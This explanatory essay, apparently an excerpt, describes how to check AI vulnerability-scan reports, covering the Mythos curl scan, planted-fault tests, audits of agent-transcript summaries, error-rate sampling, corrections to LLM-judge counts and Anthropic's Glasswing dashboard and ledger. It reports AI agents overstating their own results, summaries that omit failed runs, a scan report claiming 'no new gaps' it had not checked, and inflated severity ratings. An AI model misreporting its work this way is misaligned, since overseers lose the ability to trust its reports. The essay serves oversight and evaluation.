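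All five checks concern the code, and none covers whether curl's documentation already warns users about the behaviour. According to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's security team spent some hours on the five findings and accepted one. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that the documentation already mentions, and the team considered the other "just a bug". The acceptance rate was 20%, compared with the 11% Stenberg gives for November's batch of 45.

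F1 fits the description of a documented shortcoming, although Stenberg doesn't say which findings were the false positives. It concerns settings that make curl stricter about the certificates of a proxy, a server that relays traffic. With some encryption libraries, curl accepts these settings but ignores them without reporting an error. According to the work log, the manual limits the settings to two libraries, so a reviewer who traced F1 through the log would have found the objection there. In the log, this second encounter with F1 is instead labelled "cross-validation", even though the same system found it both times.

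The re-reading was still useful, because it led the system to reclassify one candidate, about another proxy setting, from a vulnerability to a suggestion for the documentation. Re-reading by the same system can catch a misquoted line or an overlooked check, but probably not a mistake in the standard it applies both times.

Reproducing a finding by running the code didn't establish that it was a vulnerability either. The scan reproduced two of the five findings, F1 and F4, but curl's team accepted neither as a vulnerability. The test for F4 used a server that accepted only Alice's key. A program connected with that key, then started a second transfer with Bob's key, and curl reused Alice's connection. This happened because curl's check compared two values that are always empty, so it always passed.

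The finding they accepted was F3, which the scan had checked only by reading. It affects mail and file transfers that start unencrypted and then switch to encryption. A transfer that requires strict certificate checks could reuse an open connection that had skipped them. curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity and credits a reporter "powered by Mythos". The report had recommended disclosing F3 fourth, after F4 and F2 together, then F5, then F1. Five findings are too few to show that reading works better than testing, but they do show that neither the report's ranking nor a successful test could replace the maintainers' decision.

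A fair headline on 6 May would have been "Four candidate vulnerabilities, two of them reproduced, none yet reviewed by curl". The less prominent parts of the report proved more accurate. Stenberg counts about twenty bugs in all and says there were barely any false positives.

### Testing a claim that nothing is there

The Mythos report's summary also contains the sentence "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found". A memory-safety flaw, such as the out-of-bounds read or the use-after-free, lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. In the report, the sentence describes only the first of three phases, and F5 came from the third. The post on daniel.haxx.se quotes the sentence without mentioning the phase, so readers would probably think it covers the whole scan.

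The sentence is true if it means that the first phase found none. Readers may take it to mean that curl contained none, which they can test against flaws disclosed later. This is fairly easy because curl's public records list the first and last affected release for each flaw.

1. Find the releases on either side of the scanned code. curl released version 8.20.0 on 29 April and 8.21.0 on 24 June, and the scan took place between them.
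2. Look for flaws that affect both releases. The scanned code almost certainly contained them too.
3. For flaws that affect 8.20.0 but not 8.21.0, check when somebody reported them. If that was after 6 May, the project had probably not fixed them by the time of the scan.
4. Keep only the memory-safety flaws, using the type of weakness given in each record.

Four memory-safety flaws affect both releases. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) concerns HTTP/2 server push, which lets a web server send files before the program asks for them. curl's *CVE-2026-80229* (2026) concerns connections that use add-on modules for OpenSSL, an encryption library. curl's machine-readable list also includes a flaw in FTP, a protocol for transferring files, and one in WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open to a server.

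Another three flaws affect 8.20.0 but not 8.21.0. curl's *CVE-2026-8925* (2026) describes a double free in the code for logging in to mail servers. A researcher reported it eight days after the scan. curl's *CVE-2026-9080* (2026) and *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) describe use-after-free flaws, which the project learned of on 19 and 20 May.

| Later flaw | First affected release | What the Mythos report recorded about the area |
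|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 server push | 7.44.0 | HTTP/2 file clean |
| OpenSSL add-on modules | 8.14.0 | OpenSSL certificate checks clean |
| FTP file listings | 7.21.0 | FTP file and listing parser clean |
| WebSocket uploads | 7.86.0 | WebSocket file clean |
| Mail login | 8.15.0 | Login files clean |
| Pausing a transfer at the wrong moment | 8.13.0 | No entry for the code that runs several transfers at once |
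| HTTP/2 priorities between transfers | 7.88.0 | HTTP/2 file clean |

The scanned code contained at least seven memory-safety flaws, or at least four counting only those that affect both releases. Most were in areas the report had marked clean, so incomplete coverage is not the main reason the scan missed them. The curl project rated six of them low severity and one medium, so the scan doesn't seem to have missed anything catastrophic.

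Several of these flaws depend on the order in which a program does things. The FTP flaw, for example, occurs only when a listing fails and the program then copies the transfer's settings, deletes the original, and starts another transfer. A system that reads one file at a time could easily miss such a sequence. According to the advisories for the server push and priority flaws, debugging builds of curl detect the problem when somebody performs the right steps. It would therefore have been useful for the scan to include running unusual sequences of operations under a memory-error detector.

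The number of known flaws in old code also keeps growing. An early copy of curl's page for version 8.20.0 lists 18 published flaws of all kinds, while curl's later table lists 46. A reviewer who tests a claim that something is absent should record the date of the test, because the same claim may fail a later one.

A claim that code has no flaw is easier to test when it comes with a reason, because a bare "clean" gives a reviewer nothing specific to check. The Mythos report states that before curl reuses a connection, it compares all seven options in a group of encryption settings. In September the curl project disclosed a flaw, also present in the scanned code, in which curl reuses a connection even though one of those options has changed. The report also notes that the cookie code keeps the dot at the end of a website's name, and concludes that this can only make curl more cautious. curl's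 list of flaws for version 8.20.0 includes one called "trailing dot domain super cookie". A reviewer could have tested both reasons in May.

### Planting faults

Later disclosures take months to arrive, and little-used software may never get any. A quicker test is to plant faults in a copy of the program, run the same analysis on the copy and count how many it finds.

Suppose somebody plants 20 faults and the system finds 14, or 70%. The system would then have a 30% chance of missing a similar flaw in the original program. If there were three such flaws, it would have about a 3% chance (0.3³) of missing them all. A report of zero flaws is therefore good evidence against several such flaws but weak evidence against a single one.

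The same figures can give an estimate of how many real flaws the system missed. If it also finds 7 real flaws that nobody planted, those are probably about 70% of a total of 10, so about 3 remain. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a system that detects 86% of such faults has about a 5% chance of finding all 20.

These estimates hold only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. A tester can easily plant a fault by deleting a length check, but a system that finds it may still miss a fault like the one in curl's FTP code. Undoing the fixes for past vulnerabilities produces more realistic faults. Since those vulnerabilities may be in the model's training data, the tester should preferably recreate the same kind of fault elsewhere in the program.

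The tester should also take some precautions:

- Keep the list of faults away from whoever runs the analysis.
- Remove the program's version history from the copy, and block access to the public source code, so that an agent can't find the changes by comparing the two.
- Run the analysis on an unaltered copy too. If the system reports a fault at the same place there, it didn't detect the planted one.
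- Check that each planted fault really occurs when the program runs.
- Label the altered copy clearly and delete it afterwards, so that nobody releases it.

### Summaries of agent transcripts

An agent's transcript records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received. Transcripts are often too long for a person to read, so people have another language model summarise them. In tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout, this model cites the messages behind its statements, so the reader can open a cited message and compare it with the statement.

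A link makes checking faster, and ordinary code can confirm that the cited message exists and contains the quoted words. But a person, or at least a separate test, still has to decide whether the message supports the statement. It also matters who produced the message. If the summary's statement that all tests passed links to a message in which the agent wrote "all tests pass", the link leads only to the agent's own claim. The evidence is the output of the test program, which may be several messages earlier and may show that two tests never ran.

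Suppose an agent tries to speed up the image parser with a larger buffer, a block of memory that holds data while the program works on it. The agent runs ten trials on different pictures and writes a summary, which might contain four common faults.

| Fault | What the transcript shows | What the summary claims |
|---|---|---|
| A dropped hedge | "Probably helps with large pictures, small ones not tested" | The larger buffer helps |
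| An omitted failure | Three of the ten trials crashed | The trials showed a clear improvement |
| One case presented as a pattern | One picture loaded 30% faster and six loaded about 4% faster | Pictures load 30% faster |
| A cause asserted from a coincidence | Loading sped up after the fifth trial, when somebody also restarted the machine | The buffer removed the delay |

A reviewer can find the first and third faults by following the summary's links, because the cited passages are weaker than the claims. The summary has no links to the omitted crashes, so the reviewer can find them by using ordinary code to list every trial with its settings, result and whether it finished, then comparing that list with the summary. Checking for the fourth fault requires a control, such as repeating the trials with the old buffer after another restart.

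The Mythos report contains an overstated conclusion. To find code that curl's existing tests might not reach, the scan ran curl against network ports where nothing answered. These runs used 28% of curl's functions. The work log lists the files they never touched. According to the log, the scan had already read almost all the relevant ones, which "confirmed" that it had chosen the right files to read. But commands that never reach a server give little information about which code the project's real tests miss. The log records that the scan skipped the full test run because it would have taken hours, but the summary's checklist lists only "no new gaps".

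Agents can also introduce errors when they write up their own experiments, because they choose which runs to mention. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that agents' write-ups of their own experiments overstated the results. Such overstatement matters most where no outside score exists. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most evaluations of AI research agents use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In open-ended work, a reader may have only the write-up and the log.

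Reporting only the best of many runs can make an ineffective change look impressive. Suppose that an agent tries 40 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and that scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 40 will on average score about 2.2 points above the unchanged method. A write-up that mentions only this run could be accurate in every sentence and link only to genuine outputs. The reviewer can detect the problem by counting the runs in the log, then repeating the best one several times with new random starting values. If the change does nothing, most of the 2.2-point gain should disappear.

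People who rely on a summarising tool can also test it by planting events in the transcripts it summarises. They might take 20 transcripts of successful work, insert a failed run into ten of them, and count how many of those ten summaries mention the failure. The other ten are a control, since any failure reported in their summaries is false. The failed run should appear at different points in the transcripts, because a tool that reports a failure in the last message may miss the same failure in the middle.

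## Measuring error rates and reading published totals

A reviewer who can't check every item in a report can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. If the reviewer finds no errors in the sample, the more items it includes, the lower the error rate the reviewer can rule out.

### What 50 checked items can show

Suppose the AI system has scanned hundreds of programs besides the image library. Its summary lists 2,000 findings as real, and its log holds another 10,000 rejected candidates. The reviewer numbers the 2,000 findings, uses a random number generator to pick 50, and investigates those. Checking the first 50 instead could mislead, because the system may have put its most convincing findings at the top.

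Suppose all 50 turn out to be real. If a share *p* of the whole list were false, the chance of drawing 50 real findings would be about (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. When *p* is 2%, the chance is 36%, so a list with 40 false findings would often pass. When *p* is 6%, the chance is less than 5%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 6% of the list is false.

Statisticians shorten this calculation to the *rule of three*. After *n* random checks with no errors, the upper limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is about 6% after 50 checks and 1% after 300.

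The rule accounts for chance in sampling but not for mistakes in checking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reports zero events should also ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a reviewer notices only half of the false findings and finds none in a sample of 50, the error rate could still be about 12%.

If 5 of the 50 sampled findings are false, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. That range corresponds to roughly 90 to 430 false findings in the list of 2,000. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. A random sample of 50 gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for a list of two million as for a list of 2,000.

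These calculations assume that errors occur independently. If 20 findings describe the same palette fault, one wrong assumption makes all 20 false, so checking several of them adds little information. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines reviews of 82 scientific papers, where comments on the same paper are similarly related. It therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of single comments. A reviewer can likewise group findings by fault or file and sample whole groups.

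### Sampling the rejected items

Reviewers can't tell from the 50 accepted findings how many real flaws the system rejected. Doctors have the same problem with the blood test for prostate cancer. They recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in the other men, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Checking only the positives makes a test seem to miss fewer cases than it does.

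Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit sample the unread documents to estimate what share of them are relevant. They call this share *elusion* (*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, 2021). A low elusion can still mean many missed relevant documents if the unread pile is large.

Suppose the reviewer checks 50 of the 10,000 rejected candidates and finds one real flaw. The elusion is 2%, which suggests the system missed about 200 flaws. If the accepted list contains 1,800 real flaws, the system found 90% of the total. But one real flaw in 50 is consistent with anything from about 5 to 1,060 missed flaws, so the system may have found only 63%. To show with 95% confidence that the system missed no more than 100, the reviewer would need to check 300 rejected candidates and find no real flaws.

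A clean sample, meaning one with no relevant documents, is weaker evidence if earlier samples failed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers stop reviewing once a random sample of the unread documents is clean. Otherwise, they retrain the software and draw another sample. Suppose 3% of the unread documents are relevant and retraining doesn't change that. A sample of 50 will be clean 22% of the time, but at least one of five such samples will be clean 71% of the time. A report that relies on a clean sample should therefore give the number of earlier samples.

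### Correcting a count made by an AI judge

In a large analysis, an AI judge often labels every record and a reviewer checks only a few. The judge's total is usually wrong, but the reviewer can correct it by measuring how often the judge errs.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 3,000 records as real flaws. On records whose true status people have established, it flags 80% of the real flaws (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of the rest (its *specificity*). If *θ* is the true share of real flaws, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the judge should flag a share

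*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

The first term is the real flaws that it catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07/0.75,

or about 9.3%.

| | Real flaw | No flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 224 | 136 | 360 |
| Judge clears it | 56 | 2,584 | 2,640 |
| Total | 280 | 2,720 | 3,000 |

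Only 224 of the 360 flags (62%) are right, even though the judge clears 95% of harmless records. There are so many harmless records that the remaining 5% amount to 136 false alarms.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows when the uncorrected total is too high or too low. False alarms and misses cancel out if the true share is (1 − *q*₀)/(2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is 20% for this judge. The judge counts too many flaws when real ones are rarer than that, and too few when they are more common.

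*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a scan of "skills", add-on packages for AI agents, that flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. On 200 packages with known answers, the scanner had caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and cleared 129 of 137 safe ones. Correcting for those error rates raises the share only to 26.5%, because this scanner's misses and false alarms cancel out when about 25% of packages are vulnerable. In a collection where only 2% were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag about 7%.

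A corrected total also needs an interval, because the measured error rates are themselves estimates. If people measured the judge's error rates on 100 real flaws and 100 harmless records, the formula used by Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about 2% to 14% for the true share. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. With 400 harmless records instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 6% to 12%. Because harmless records are plentiful, adding more of them is often the easiest improvement.

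### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge errs as often on the records it counts as on the records used to test it. The second assumption can easily fail. If the judge clears only 88% of harmless records in a new program, it will flag 12% of records even if the program has no flaws. A reviewer who still assumed that the judge clears 95% of harmless records would estimate the true share at 9.3% when it is zero.

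The formula also divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which measures how well the judge separates real from false. This value is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. When it is low, the division magnifies any mistake in the measured error rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points. Each model needed its own error rates because the judge scored only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates with every corrected total and making a weaker claim if the judge is poor. For security findings, this means testing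 the judge separately on each scanner's output.

No correction can recover the true rate from a total of zero. With *p* = 0, the formula gives an impossible −6.7% for the judge in the first example. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an AI agent that takes food orders and the automatic check meant to stop bad versions of it. The check passed all 100 test conversations, but people confirmed 23 different defects in them.

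The judge had detected such defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the automatic check never used those notes. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A reviewer who sees a total of zero should therefore find out which events could have raised it, then feed in a known failure to see whether the total changes.

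### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes the running totals on an online dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Each total is a count of something different.

| Total on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Crashes and suspected flaws, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
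| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Reports sent to maintainers |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Reports sent without the firms' review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws with a released fix |

The dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2% (6,009 / 6,376). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a true positive as a finding that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and faults that maintainers won't fix. A maintainer may decline to fix a fault because it falls outside the project's threat model or the code rarely runs. The rate therefore measures whether faults exist, but not whether they are new or cross a security boundary. By a similar standard, curl's November batch would score 91% instead of 11%.

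Counting duplicates can change a rate as well as a total. Suppose a scan reports one real palette fault 20 times, along with 40 separate findings, half of which are real. Its true positive rate is 67% (40 of 60) if the reviewer counts every finding, but 51% (21 of 41) if the reviewer counts duplicates once.

The 94.2% figure is also weak evidence about the 3,225 direct reports, which make up 63% of all the reports maintainers received. Anthropic sends some reports directly because the maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and the dashboard includes a warning that these may contain false positives.

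The fix rate depends on the denominator, since the 629 patches are 1.7% of all candidates but 12.4% of reported flaws. The first percentage is low mostly because candidates are still waiting for review, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The second will probably rise for the reports already sent, because maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest ones.

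### How many candidates are real

The totals set limits on how many of the 37,966 candidates are real, though the exact number is unknown. The firms confirmed 6,009 and rejected 367, which leaves 31,590 that they have not reviewed. The number of valid candidates is therefore between 6,009 (15.8%), if all the unreviewed ones are false, and 37,599 (99.0%), if they are all real. Both limits assume that the firms' verdicts are correct and rely on the dashboard's broad definition of "valid".

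Applying the 94.2% rate to every candidate would give about 35,800 valid findings, but the reviewed candidates were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or highly severe. Those might be real more often than the rest because the evidence for them is clearer, or less often because the model exaggerates. We can't determine which from the published totals.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, includes a projection of this kind for the most serious findings. Anthropic's model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of them and agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied this share to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This method is safer than mixing severities, but it still assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed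 ones. Without that assumption, the total could have been anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

The gap between candidates and reviews has been growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews, a reviewed share of about 21%. That share then fell to about 17% in under four weeks.

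A small random sample would narrow the limits more than thousands of further reviews in order of severity. If the firms reviewed a random 400 of the unreviewed candidates, they could estimate the valid share of all unreviewed candidates to within about 5 percentage points, and of all 37,966 candidates to within about 4. Those 400 reviews would be one-sixteenth of the number they have already done.

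### VulnCheck's objections

The most detailed criticism of these totals comes from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and advertises it beneath the same posts. That commercial interest is a reason to check its arithmetic, and readers can do so because the underlying totals are public.

Anthropic also publishes a *ledger*, a list with one entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a VulnCheck post from September, compared the ledger with the dashboard. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Different parts of the ledger also gave different CVE totals, 70 and 82. By November the dashboard counted 629 patched findings, and the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Perhaps the ledger marks a finding as fixed only when its details become public, but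 Anthropic doesn't say so in its definitions, and the discrepancy remains a valid objection until somebody explains it.

Garrity also doubted the true positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker because Anthropic's definition of "withdrawn" covers retracted findings, known issues, and entries whose details were edited, since an edit creates a new entry. The number of fixes also depends mainly on how fast maintainers work.

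By November, 419 entries had been withdrawn. In the worst case, if every one had been a false finding that the firms had wrongly confirmed, the true positive rate would fall from 94.2% to 87.7%. The real effect must be smaller, because some withdrawals were only edits and many ledger entries never went to the firms.

In the ledger, a duplicate is a bug that Anthropic itself found twice, while bugs that were already known are listed under "withdrawn". In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) mistakenly took a rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 as a sign that other people were finding the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity had better evidence of such overlap in September, when 18 of the published findings turned out to have had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

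Anthropic's November update removed these duplicates, which had inflated October's reported and acknowledged totals. Both totals fell, and someone who compared the two months without reading the notes might have thought that Anthropic had withdrawn reports.

VulnCheck also asked why the true positive rate had risen to 94.2%, and here the totals do look odd. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports August totals of 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid.

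| | 26 August | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 5,008 | 6,376 | +1,368 |
| Valid | 4,576 | 6,009 | +1,433 |
| Not valid | 432 | 367 | −65 |

The number of valid findings rose by more than the number of reviews. New reviews alone can't cause that, so Anthropic must have reclassified or removed some of the earlier reviews. There may be a good reason, such as a firm correcting its verdicts, but Anthropic doesn't mention these two totals in its notes on the November update. The rise from 91.4% to 94.2% is therefore poor evidence that the model became more accurate.

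According to the dashboard, the number of true positives is "only one proxy for impact", and patches are a more reliable one, though slow to appear. This caveat is a reason not to read 94.2% as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't explain the mismatched totals.

Errors can also enter when other people repeat a total. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, unique vulnerabilities. That number is 7,349 entries minus duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes roughly 3,200 reports that no outside firm had reviewed. The article also says that 4,866 is almost 13% of 5,276, but it is 92% of 5,276 and 13% of the 37,966 candidates. A reader can catch mistakes like these by redoing each division and checking what the denominator counts.

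### The severity gap

Garrity's September post compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic replies on its dashboard that maintainers often follow their own rules, which Claude can't see, so one maintainer may rate a flaw critical and another may rate it low.

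Comparisons with the outside firms give very different results.

| Claude compared with | Findings compared | Claude: high or critical | Other rater: high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, May | 1,752 that Claude had rated high or critical | 100% | 62% |
| Maintainers, September | Ledger entries with a maintainer's rating | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| Firms, November | 1,868 ledger entries that the firms reviewed | 77% | 76% |

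The three groups of findings differ, so the last row may not mean that the gap has closed. The May group contained only findings that Claude had rated highly, so the firms could only lower its share, and the 9.4% that proved invalid also counted against Claude. The November group contains only findings that reached the ledger, and those that the firms downgraded may be less likely to reach it because Anthropic reports the most severe findings first. Maintainers have rated only some findings, usually in a published advisory.

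Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88.0% of the November group, but the firms rated 65% of the findings "high", so rating every finding "high" would have matched them 65% of the time. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated "critical", the firms agreed on only 170 (56%) and rated another 110 "high". A maintainer could reasonably use Claude's "critical" ratings to decide what to examine first, but they are too unreliable to justify an emergency release.

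It is hard to find out why the ratings differ. Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026) that the ledger gives the ratings without the factors behind them, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Listing those factors would show whether, for example, Claude assumed that the image parser ran on a public server while a maintainer assumed that it ran on the user's own computer.

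### What a published hash proves

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so readers have to take many of its totals on trust. In June, Schneier (2026) objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and thought there was "something fishy about the data". The ledger partly addresses this by letting Anthropic commit to the text of a report before anyone else can read it.

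It does this with a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, which produces a 128-character code from a text of any length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same code or to recover the text from the code.

Suppose Anthropic finds the palette flaw in May. It writes the report, calculates the hash and publishes only the hash. When the report comes out in September, a reader calculates its hash and compares it with the one in the ledger. If they match, nobody has altered the report since the hash appeared.

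The hashed file includes the code version, the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the severity ratings at that time. Anthropic therefore can't quietly add a detail it learned later from the maintainer's fix, or lower a rating that turned out to be exaggerated.

The hash can't show that the report is true, because a report about a nonexistent function also has a valid hash. The reader still has to look up the function and run the test.

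The hash also doesn't show when Anthropic found the flaw. The date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. By September the ledger had received only two bulk updates, according to Garrity, so an entry dated June may have appeared much later. To prove that a hash existed on a given day, a reader needs a copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved that day.

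The owner of a set of hashes can mislead readers by revealing only some of the texts. Someone who publishes one hash for "heads" and another for "tails" can always reveal the right one after the coin lands. To guard against this, Anthropic never removes a hash, so readers can count the entries that stay sealed or are withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before publishing its text, readers can't tell whether it was false or merely edited.

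Outsiders will soon be able to check more of the reports. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) shortens the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Anthropic will also publish serious reports that have passed the old deadline, after giving maintainers another 30 days. Some of those flaws will still be unfixed, so outsiders will be able to test findings that maintainers doubted or ignored as well as those they fixed. Checking a random sample of the published reports would give an error rate that doesn't depend on Anthropic or the firms it hired, although the rate would apply only to published reports.
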